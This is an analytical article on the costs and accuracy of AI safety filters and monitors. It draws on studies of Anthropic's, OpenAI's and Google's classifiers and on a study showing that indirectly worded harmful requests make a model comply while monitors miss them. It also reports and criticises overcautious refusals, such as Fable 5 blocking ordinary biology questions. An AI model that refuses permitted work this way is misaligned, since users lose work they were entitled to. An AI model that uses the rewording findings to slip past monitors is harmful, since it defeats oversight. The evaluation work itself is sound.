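Tests of Fable 5 also show a small effect on average and a large one in particular subjects. The company Vals AI scored the model twice, once accepting answers from the fallback model and once counting every refusal as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the newer model's overall score fell by about one percentage point, while its score on SRE Bench, where 74% of tasks had needed the fallback, fell from 22.90% to 10.69%. These drops apply to users without a fallback, and users who get the weaker model's answer lose less.

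Refusals were most severe in LatchBio's tests, where Fable 5.1 refused all of the company's long biology tasks and answered only 7 of 100 on one of its benchmarks. But it never refused tasks about animals commonly used in research, such as zebrafish and mice, so some biologists would be affected less than others. The refusal rate also varied with the software used to run the model. On one set of tasks, it was 49.3% with one program and 16.8% with another.

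Constellation Research makes the same criticism of Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. It argues that a small share of use can include the people for whom the model matters most. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard on AI development to be concentrated in this way. The Fable 5 system card, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, estimates that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard would affect 30% of those organisations' requests if they produced 0.1% of the traffic, or 3% if they were heavy users who produced 1%.

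Clustering changes who bears the cost of false blocks. It can also raise the total, because a toxicologist usually loses more from a blocked toxicology question than a curious reader does. If all the false flags in the running example fell on specialists who lost $50 each time, instead of $1, H would have to exceed about $5,300 to justify the filter. The imaginary catastrophe, at $10,000, would still be enough. The break-even rule would then favour a system that gave some specialists almost nothing, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Someone could reasonably call that unfair even if the total came out positive.

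### When the alternative is no release

The cost of a filter has so far meant what users lose compared with having the same model unfiltered. Defenders of filters reply that the developer might not have released the model without one. Compared with no release, every benign request the filter lets through is a gain.

Anthropic made this argument for Fable 5. Dianne Na Penn, one of its heads of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the company released the model when it did largely because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic later said that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Even if the filter blocks every question a biologist asks, the biologist may be no worse off than under a delay, since an older model still answers those questions.

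The reply holds only if the developer would withhold the model without the filter, and outsiders usually have only the developer's word for that. A company that would have released the model anyway, perhaps under pressure from competitors, can't count the release's whole value as a benefit of the filter. The export controls on Fable 5 are a less hypothetical example, because users had already lost the model. Anthropic restored access on 1 July 2026, after adding the classifier that flagged routine coding more often. Most users were probably better off with a few more fallbacks than without Fable 5.

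Even if a developer would otherwise have withheld a model, that justifies only as much filtering as the release requires. If a narrower filter would also have made the release safe enough, the extra false flags had no benefit. The benefit of releasing with a filter also lasts only as long as the delay it avoids. If the alternative to Fable 5's broad biology filter was a two-month wait, the filter gave users two months of earlier access. After that, it should be compared with the more precise filter that Anthropic could have had ready by then.

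## What tests on prepared prompts show about filters

Researchers usually test a filter on prompts already labelled harmful or harmless. The labels let them measure t and f directly, which is hard to do on real traffic. But the filter's precision in the test doesn't apply to real use, because the researchers chose what share of the prompts would be harmful.

### Why a balanced test overstates precision

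In many test sets, about half the prompts are harmful. With an even split, precision is t/(t + f). The filter in the running example catches 95% of harmful requests (t) and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones (f), so its precision on such a test set would be 99%. When only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, its precision is 0.9%.

The odds form of Bayes' rule converts a filter's precision on a test set into its precision in real use. If half the test prompts are harmful, the odds that a flag is correct are t/f, where t is the share of harmful prompts flagged and f is the share of harmless prompts flagged. Multiplying these odds by π/(1 − π), where π is the share of real requests that are harmful, gives the odds in real use, provided that t and f stay the same. For example, a filter with 95% precision on a balanced test has odds of 19 to 1. If 1 in 1,000 real requests is harmful, the odds fall to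 19 to 999, and only about 2% of flags are correct.

Papers often report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, so it also depends on the base rate. The filter in the running example would have an F1 of 0.97 on a balanced set and 0.02 in use. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) shows a smaller drop for a filter that reads a model's internal activations while the model writes its answer. On fixed answers from three test sets, one version of the filter scored between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model wrote its own answers to prompts from test sets of the same names, the scores fell to between 0.54 and 0.76, although the filter still classified 96% of answers correctly on average. The report attributes the low scores largely to the rarity of unsafe answers. The labels may also explain part of the drop, since in the second test they came from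 a majority vote of three other filters.

A test set with almost no harmless prompts can make a useless filter look good. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish filter on a set in which 97% of the prompts concerned crime. They calculated that a filter that labelled every prompt as crime, and did nothing else, would have an F1 of 0.91. When they used this set to choose the threshold at which their own filter flagged a prompt, it flagged every safe prompt as crime. They then chose the threshold again with more safe text, which made the filter usable, but it caught fewer of the harmful prompts.

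### Recalculating precision for rarer harm

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, recalculated precision for a commercial filter called Tuteliq Detect. Platforms with young users can run it on the messages people send each other, and the same arithmetic applies to filters on requests to an AI model. Tuzhykov used language models to write 2,332 test cases, about half of them harmful. The company that paid for the study was working for the filter's vendor, though Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control.

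The table gives the results for English messages. The last three columns are cautious estimates, which combine the lowest plausible recall with the highest plausible false positive rate.

| Type of harm | Precision on the test set | If 1% of messages are harmful | If 5% are | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 95.7% | 8.3% | 32.1% | 49.9% |
| Bullying | 98.1% | 11.9% | 41.4% | 59.9% |
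| Money-mule recruitment | 98.2% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
| Payment fraud | 100% | 19.5% | 55.7% | 72.7% |
| Romance scams | 100% | 20.0% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 100% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 73.4% |

With the rates Tuzhykov measured, precision at a 1% base rate would be between 18% and 36% in the first three rows. In the other three, the filter made no false flags, so the measured precision is 100% at any base rate. But each of those rows rests on fewer than 120 harmless messages. A filter that wrongly flags 3.2% of harmless messages could plausibly make no mistakes on so few, and at a 1% base rate only about one in five of its flags would be correct.

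Harmful requests are much rarer in chat, so testing a chat filter properly takes far more prompts. In the running example, half of the flags are correct only if the false positive rate is about 0.0095%. By Tuzhykov's statistical method, showing that a filter's rate is that low would require it to process about 40,000 harmless prompts without a false flag. A perfect result on a few hundred prompts therefore can't show whether most of a chat filter's flags would be false.

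### How the false positive rate depends on the prompts

A larger test would still give the wrong false positive rate if its harmless prompts differed from real ones. Tuzhykov made most of the harmless messages resemble harmful ones. The filter flagged 5.8% of those made by lightly editing a harmful message to remove the harm, and 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topics. It flagged none of the 99 everyday messages on unrelated subjects. The overall false positive rate therefore depends on how many messages of each kind Tuzhykov included.

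Tests on easy prompts give much lower rates. The *SingProbe Technical Report* compares filters on two sets of mathematics problems and one set each of programming exercises, general instructions and simple science questions. Nearly all the filters flagged nothing in the mathematics and programming sets. They flagged between 0.02% and 0.65% of prompts on average across all five sets. These figures may be slightly too high, because nobody had checked that every prompt was harmless.

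In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested existing filters on more varied prompts. The table gives the false positive rates of two of these filters, WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 4.

| Harmless prompts | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 0% | 0.2% |
| General instructions | 0.4% | 0.2% |
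| Exam questions in many subjects | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Harmless questions with alarming words | 0.8% | 7.2% |

The last row uses XSTest, a set of prompts that researchers wrote to test whether models refuse harmless questions. Llama Guard 4 flagged these prompts at 36 times the rate it flagged mathematics problems, which in the running example would raise the number of false flags from about 20,000 to 720,000. But WildGuard flagged a larger share of the exam questions than of the prompts written to look dangerous, so a developer can't assume that a borderline set will show a filter's highest false-flag rate.

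A developer who knows what its users ask about can use these rates to estimate its overall false positive rate, which is the average of the rates for each kind of request, weighted by how common each kind is. If 90% of benign requests resembled the general instructions and 10% resembled the exam questions, Llama Guard 4 would wrongly flag about 0.5% of all benign requests, and roughly two-thirds of those flags would fall on the exam questions.

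A low false positive rate also has to be considered alongside recall. Prompt Guard 2, another filter that Lee and colleagues tested, flagged almost none of the harmless prompts but missed 91% of one set of harmful requests.

### Which harmful requests a filter catches

Models already refuse many harmful requests, and a filter that blocks one of these prevents no harmful answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured recall separately on the requests a model would answer and those it would refuse.

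Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and used a language model to produce three versions of each. The versions, which Karne calls blunt, direct and indirect, asked for the same thing but differed in how openly they stated the harm. Two people checked a sample of 100 requests and judged that the versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases. They usually agreed that the indirect version was the least explicit, but often disagreed with the intended order of the other two.

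Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, received each request eight times. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Its answers to the less explicit versions were usually still harmful. For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version but answered a softer one, and two automated graders both found a harmful answer to 297 of those.

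Karne then tested seven filters, or monitors. Four were text classifiers that read the request, and three read the model's internal activations. To compare them fairly, Karne set each one to flag 1% of 10,000 benign messages from the WildChat collection. The table gives their recall.

| Monitor | Direct, model refuses | Direct, model answers | Indirect, model refuses | Indirect, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
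| Llama Guard 3 | 83% | 35% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 91% | 69% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 89% | 73% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 78% | 39% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 84% | 35% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 97% | 68% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 78% | 28% | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. On the indirect versions, the gap ranged from almost nothing for gpt-oss-safeguard to more than sixfold for Llama Guard 3. Of the 344 requests the model answered only in a softer version, the best monitor missed 153 and the worst missed 321.

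AUROC, a common summary score, hides most of this gap. It measures the chance that a filter rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random benign one. Qwen3Guard scored a seemingly good 0.85 on the indirect requests but caught only 26% of those the model answered. A filter can rank most harmful requests above a typical benign one and still miss them, because at a false positive rate of 1% it catches only the requests it ranks above 99% of benign ones.

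The requests the model answers might be milder, in which case the monitors would be right to treat them as less serious. Karne checked this by sorting the requests into eight kinds of harm. Taken together, the four text classifiers had higher recall on refused requests than on answered ones in all eight categories, though a few classifiers showed the reverse in particular categories. The overall pattern also appeared with a second model, Qwen3-32B, but the gap was smaller and almost disappeared for gpt-oss-safeguard on indirect requests.

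Karne thinks the model and the monitors tend to miss the same requests because both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's internal activations to resemble those produced by blunter wording, without changing the text. The classifier then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the model had answered, up from 26%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A change derived only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the classifier was reacting to bluntness even without any harmful content. Karne tested only one classifier this way and treats the result as supporting evidence rather than proof.

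The study's results may not apply to the filters that companies use against biological weapons. Karne left out 29 requests, mostly about biology, that the language model producing the versions refused to rewrite. The monitors were also general-purpose, whereas a company can train a filter on a narrow list of dangerous subjects.

### Changing the threshold or the pool of chats

When Karne allowed WildGuard to flag 10% of benign messages instead of 1%, it let through 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177. In the running example, that setting would raise false flags from about 100,000 to 1 million.

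The monitors caught few of these requests at stricter settings. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best of the four text classifiers missed 298 of the 344, and Qwen3Guard missed all of them. Even that rate is twice the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' newest filter flagged. Their filter was built for a narrower purpose, so these results don't show how much it misses, but they do show that recall measured at a 1% false positive rate can be far higher than recall at a stricter setting.

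Karne also tried the thresholds on a second pool of benign chats, from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. Thresholds that had flagged 1% of WildChat messages flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS messages. On benign requests like those in the second pool, the filter in the running example could therefore produce 200,000 to 360,000 false flags instead of 100,000.

Bringing the rate back down to 1% on the second pool made the monitors miss more of the 344 requests. WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 245 to 330. A developer who sets a threshold on one collection of chats may therefore have to choose between many more false flags and much lower recall when the users change.

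### Why extra monitors added little

Developers sometimes run several monitors and block a request if any of them flags it. This should let fewer harmful requests through if the monitors miss different ones.

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But the pair flagged 1.8% of benign messages. At a looser threshold that also flagged 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 requests, so most of the pair's improvement came from accepting more false flags.

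When Karne limited each pair of monitors to blocking 1% of benign messages in total, no pair that blocked on either monitor's flag beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped for one pair, which let 133 requests through. Running all seven monitors together within the 1% limit let 184 through, more than the best monitor did alone. In most pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

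All of Karne's monitors classified the request before the model answered it. An exchange classifier, which also reads the answer, might detect harmful content in an answer to an innocent-looking request, but Karne didn't test one.

### What retraining gained and cost

Karne also retrained Qwen3Guard to rely less on explicit wording, using 450 of the 647 requests for training and the rest for testing. After every round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of benign WildChat messages. The table gives the results on test prompts. The last column again uses XSTest, the set of harmless questions with alarming words.

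| Training | Recall on indirect requests the model answers | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless questions with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
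| The same, with extra safeguards against false flags | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training only on harmful requests in three indirect styles led the classifier to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same styles removed most of that error. The final version was also trained on harmless requests that contained alarming words, with a penalty for changes in how it classified harmless text. It still flagged twelve times as many of the harmless questions with alarming words as the original classifier did.

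These extra false flags would barely change the overall rate, which the threshold held at about 1% of WildChat messages. They would affect people who use alarming words for ordinary purposes, such as a programmer who asks how to kill a running process. Retraining Llama Guard 3 added more false flags of this kind. It raised recall on the answered indirect requests from 5% to 90%, but it also raised the false positive rate on the questions with alarming words from 1.6% to 13.3%, even with the extra safeguards.

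A developer might try to fix this by training on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. When Karne added 1,350 such prompts to the training on original wording, recall on the answered indirect requests fell to 4%, apparently because the classifier had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. When Karne added them to the training on all three versions, recall on those requests stayed high, but the classifier lost its improvement on harmful test sets it had never seen.

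### The value of a filter when the model already refuses

Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests in the running example are like Karne's direct ones, and the developer uses Qwen3Guard at a false positive rate of 1%. Without a filter, the model would answer 11% of them, or 110. Qwen3Guard catches 69% of those, so it prevents about 76 harmful answers. It flags about 890 harmful requests in total, but the model would have refused the other 814 anyway. The developer accepts almost 100,000 false flags to prevent those 76 answers.

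The result depends heavily on how people word their requests. The table applies Karne's figures for the same model and classifier to all three versions.

| Wording of the 1,000 requests | Answered without a filter | Answers prevented | Answers that get through | False flags per answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 19 | 14 | 5 | about 7,200 |
| Direct | 110 | 76 | 34 | about 1,300 |
| Indirect | 526 | 137 | 389 | about 730 |

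The filter prevents the fewest answers when people ask directly, because the model itself refuses nearly all of those requests. It prevents the most answers when people ask indirectly, but it also lets the most through. With the other six monitors, the number of answers prevented for direct requests ranges from about 31 to 80.

The break-even rule can take the model's own refusals into account. Let a be the share of harmful requests that the model would answer and r the filter's recall on those requests. If H is the harm averted by preventing one answer, the filter is worth running when

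H/C > (1 − π)f / (πar)

In the direct case, the right-hand side is about 1,300, compared with about 105 when the filter was credited with every harmful request it flagged. A filter that is clearly worth running in front of a model that never refuses may therefore do more harm than good in front of a more cautious one.

This calculation leaves out some of the filter's value. The main reason to put a filter in front of a model that refuses is that an attacker may find a way to make the model comply. If that happened, a would rise, and the filter could block many requests that the model would once have refused. In Karne's results, wording that made the model comply also made the monitors miss more, which weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. A developer can also use flags on refused requests to find accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous help.

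The calculation may also overstate the number of answers prevented. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied once in eight attempts, so people who ask only once would get fewer than 110 answers without the filter.

### What written test prompts leave out

Karne's requests were single messages in English, while people using a chatbot often ask follow-up questions or attach files. A request can look harmless on its own but dangerous in light of earlier messages, or the reverse. Tuzhykov found that Tuteliq Detect's recall was lower on conversations than on single messages (87.7% versus 92.7%) and its false positive rate was higher (3.1% versus 1.0%). Tests on single messages may therefore overstate how well a filter works on conversations.

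Results in English may not hold in other languages. Tuteliq Detect caught at least as many harmful messages in Ukrainian as in English, but it also flagged more of the harmless ones (4.3% compared with 1.3%). All of the false flags on messages originally written in Ukrainian were on harmless messages made by lightly editing harmful ones. There were only 36 of these edited messages, so the difference could come from how they were written rather than from the language.

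A filter's recall can also depend on the source of the test prompts. Tuzhykov used three families of language models to write the cases, and recall was 93.6% on those from Claude, 89.5% on those from Gemini and 67.9% on those from Qwen. Only 28 of the Qwen cases were harmful, so the last figure is rough. Still, the filter may miss more harmful messages when people write them. Tuzhykov planned to include messages written by people but ran out of time.

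Real users also rephrase a refused question or go elsewhere, which a test on a fixed list of prompts can't capture. Even repeating the same prompt may succeed. When Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 cases to the same version of Tuteliq Detect three times, the decision changed at least once for 3.2% of them. Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure false positives on a sample of their own traffic, since no prepared test can supply the base rate there.

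## How often filters flag real traffic

Anthropic has published several counts of how often its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flag real traffic.

### The first figure, from 2025

Anthropic's first prototype of Constitutional Classifiers was hard to break but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, the company reported testing an improved version on 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, which means they stopped about 95% of the attacks the model would otherwise have answered.

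Anthropic measured the filters' effect on ordinary users with a random sample of 5,000 conversations from its free and paid chat service. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The rise was not statistically significant, and the sample is about as consistent with no rise as with a rise of 0.76 points. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

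In their 2026 paper on the next version, Cunningham and colleagues call the same 0.38% a refusal rate on production traffic, which is slightly different from a rise in refusals. A rise in refusals excludes requests that the filter flags but the model would have refused anyway, while a flag rate includes them. The older system's flag rate could therefore have been higher than 0.38%.

### How the newer system reaches 0.05%

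The newer system, Constitutional Classifiers++, first applies a linear probe to the model's internal activations while the model writes its answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. It smooths the score over neighbouring words so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe.

The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

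If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The system then flags the exchange if the weighted average of the two scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier, is high enough.

On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In 10 million exchanges, those rates would produce about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 flags. The system therefore flagged about 0.9% of the exchanges the probe escalated and cleared the rest.

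These figures come from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system usually scores real traffic without affecting what users receive. This gives a realistic mix of requests but doesn't show how users react to refusals, so the flag rate could rise or fall once the system starts blocking.

The probe also explains most of the compute saved over the team's previous cascade. That cascade ran a small classifier on all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a second classifier that used three times as much compute. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small classifier took about 0.33 units and the second check 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The newer system's probe uses almost no compute, and its second classifier runs on 5.5% of traffic, which takes about 0.055 units. That is about an eighth of the previous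 total, which matches the saving the researchers report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newer system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### Why the earlier system has two different rates

Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But in a direct comparison of four systems, Cunningham and colleagues report a rate much lower than 0.38% for the earlier generation.

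| System | Share of real traffic flagged | Computing cost, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters (earlier generation) | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade with a probe (newest) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The 0.073% figure is for the researchers' rebuilt version of the earlier system. They set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in the WildChat collection and measured its refusals during its first week on real traffic. The 0.38% figure is for the original system and comes from a small sample. The newest system flags about 32% less traffic than the rebuilt version, while the 87% reduction is relative to the original.

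The newest system also flags more than the two systems developed in between. It would add about 1,400 flags per 10 million exchanges compared with the cascade without a probe. It may also catch more harm, since testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older cascade, but one weakness is too few to be confident of the difference. The systems guarded different models at different times, so some of the variation in flag rates may come from differences in traffic.

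The researchers had also set the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but it flagged only 0.038% of Anthropic's traffic. Karne's monitors flagged two to three times as many messages as intended when the collection of chats changed, so a filter's flag rate can be above or below its target.

### Why the first stage can be wrong so often

If the probe refused every exchange it now escalates, it would refuse 110 times as many as the full system does. The full system's false positive rate is the probe's false positive rate multiplied by the share of the probe's false alarms that are still refused at the final decision, so the system can refuse few exchanges even when the probe's rate is high.

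The first stage must miss little, because the second classifier never examines what the first one lets through. When Cunningham and colleagues built the cascade without a probe, they set its first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attack attempts. That threshold sent about a tenth of all traffic to the second classifier.

How many false alarms the second stage removes depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The researchers compared how different classifiers ranked attempts to break the safeguards. The probe's rankings matched those of a separate text classifier less closely than two text classifiers' rankings matched each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. This suggests that the two miss different attacks, but it doesn't show that they wrongly flag different benign requests, because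 the comparison used attack attempts.

Used alone, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. If the second classifier tends to make the same mistakes, most of the requests that both stages wrongly flag will come from scientists.

The final score also keeps part of the probe's error. Suppose positive scores mean "harmful", the system flags anything above zero, and a harmless exchange gets +4 from the probe and −3 from the second classifier. The combined score is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 3 = 0.85, so the system flags the exchange even though the second classifier rated it harmless. Clearing every exchange that the second classifier rates harmless would avoid this false flag, but it would also let through every attack that classifier missed.

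### OpenAI's topic filter and monitor

Unlike Anthropic's probe, which escalates exchanges that look harmful, OpenAI's first stage escalates everything it identifies as being about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this stage as a fast classifier that sends the content to a reasoning model, the monitor, which decides whether an answer contains forbidden help. The two stages cover all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning models and check users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

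In OpenAI's tests for an earlier product, the topic classifier caught 96% of biology conversations, and 74% of the conversations it flagged were about biology. The monitor caught 84% of dangerous content, and 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI deliberately favoured recall over precision and acknowledged that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

The monitor's precision in testing doesn't apply to real use, because OpenAI tested it on borderline cases and on attacks that an earlier monitor had missed. If half of the test cases were dangerous, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones, and if a quarter were dangerous, it wrongly flagged about 15%. Ordinary biology questions are easier to judge than borderline ones, so the false positive rate should be lower in real use, but dangerous requests are also much rarer, which lowers precision.

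When requests are escalated by topic, only the monitor distinguishes dangerous biology requests from ordinary ones. Suppose 100,000 of 10 million requests concern biology and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of them. That would produce about 5,000 false flags, all affecting people who asked about biology. Anthropic's newest system would produce about the same number of flags in total across 10 million exchanges.

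OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity. The second stage resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, one of the monitors that Karne tested. OpenAI's description of this system includes no recall, precision or flag rate.

What happens after OpenAI flags a message depends on the customer, so even a published flag rate would not show how often it refuses requests. OpenAI blocks individual high-risk messages from customers whose data it doesn't retain, unless they have joined its programme for vetted security users. For customers whose data it does retain, it monitors use and takes action against malicious accounts later. OpenAI expects the monitoring to flag some valuable security work, which is one reason for the vetting programme.

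OpenAI has also published a figure closer to a base rate, though for a different kind of harm. It took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, so about 1 in 2,100 would not. This is the base rate that matters for a filter that checks answers, though it doesn't measure how many users ask for harassment, because the model refuses some of them. If such a filter flagged 0.1% of all answers, at most 47% of its flags could be correct.

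### Google's probes

Google also uses probes to detect misuse in its public Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes, which tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to filter because they closely resemble defensive work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming.

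The researchers measured error rates on test sets, some of which used real user traffic with personal details removed. The table compares their chosen probe design, at two settings, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model they instructed to classify the same prompts.

| Error | Probe, final setting | Probe, stricter setting | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
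| Ordinary very long coding prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attack conversations missed | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% |

At its final setting, the probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary short coding prompts. The stricter setting cut both rates by about 70% but roughly doubled the share of short attack requests that the probe missed.

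A false positive rate of 0.7% would produce about 70,000 false flags in 10 million benign requests. That is 14 times the total number of flags from Anthropic's newest system, but the two filters detect different things. A request for help with a nerve agent is easier to distinguish from everyday chat than a request for attack code is from ordinary programming.

To choose the final setting, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors in which the false positive rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the share of attacks missed. This choice implies a value for H/C, the harm averted by blocking a harmful request relative to the cost of a false block. When harm is rare, false flags cost about fC per request and missed attacks cost π(1 − t)H. A weighting of ten to one means that C = 10πH, so

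H/C = 1/(10π)

If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, the final setting counts a missed attack as 1,000 times as bad as a false flag. The stricter setting, which came from a weighting of 50 to 1, counts it as 200 times as bad. The researchers used that weighting first but abandoned it because the probes missed too many attacks.

The researchers weighted errors on harmless security questions one twenty-fifth as heavily as errors on ordinary prompts, because they considered occasional mistakes on security questions acceptable. The prompts they used to set the threshold included no such questions. The threshold therefore accounts for false flags on ordinary users but not on security workers, who would be falsely flagged much more often.

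Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. It passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade used Flash on fewer than 10% of prompts and made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Flash doesn't recheck prompts with high or low scores, so the cascade can correct the probe's false alarms only in the uncertain range. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the second classifier checks every flag.

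### What a flag rate of 0.05% leaves unknown

Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate sets an upper limit on the filter's precision but doesn't determine it. Precision can't exceed π/F, the share of requests that are harmful divided by the share that are flagged. The table applies this limit to 10 million requests, of which the filter flags 5,000.

| Base rate | Harmful requests | Highest possible precision | Fewest possible false flags |
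|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2% | 4,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 4,990 |

Most of the flags must be false if fewer than 1 request in 4,000 is harmful. The rate is very likely that low if "harmful" means that the user intends to build a weapon, since Anthropic's scan of 133 million contractor exchanges found no clear case of misuse. This is less certain if "harmful" covers any request for dangerous content, because honest researchers also ask for some of it.

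The flag rate also limits the false positive rate, even if nobody knows the base rate. The filter can't wrongly flag more requests than it flags in total, so it flags at most about 0.05% of benign requests, or 1 in 2,000. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that the filter flagged. The limit applies only to this narrow filter. Anthropic's later figure for Fable 5, less than 5% of sessions, covers broader safeguards and counts sessions instead of queries.

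A developer could measure precision without labelling all of its traffic. If experts read 500 randomly chosen flags, they could estimate the share that were correct to within about five percentage points. They could then multiply the share of mistaken flags by the flag rate to get a close estimate of the false positive rate. Recall is much harder to measure. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the 9,995,000 requests the filter didn't flag would contain at most 100 harmful ones, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would probably contain none.

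## Filters that block whole topics on purpose

The Anthropic filter that flagged 0.05% of traffic targets a narrow range of dangerous content. For Claude Fable 5, the company used much broader filters that caught most requests about biology, then narrowed them over the following months.

### The June launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its earlier models had blocked only a small selection of questions related to biological weapons, but Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which matters in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

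The company therefore made Fable 5 fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on most requests about biology and chemistry. The cybersecurity filters covered hacking tasks in general as well as attacks on specific software flaws. Another filter targeted distillation, the practice of training a competing model on Claude's answers. Users saw a notice whenever one of these filters switched models.

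A filter that blocks nearly every biology request catches nearly all the harmful ones, so its true positive rate is high. Its false positive rate within biology is almost as high, so t/f is close to 1 and a flag is little evidence of whether a biology request is harmful. If the filter blocked all 100,000 biology requests in the earlier example, 500 of them harmful, 99,500 of its flags would be false. Its precision would be 0.5%, the same as the base rate among biology requests.

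Users soon found that the filters blocked other harmless requests besides the caterpillar question. The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but thought its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

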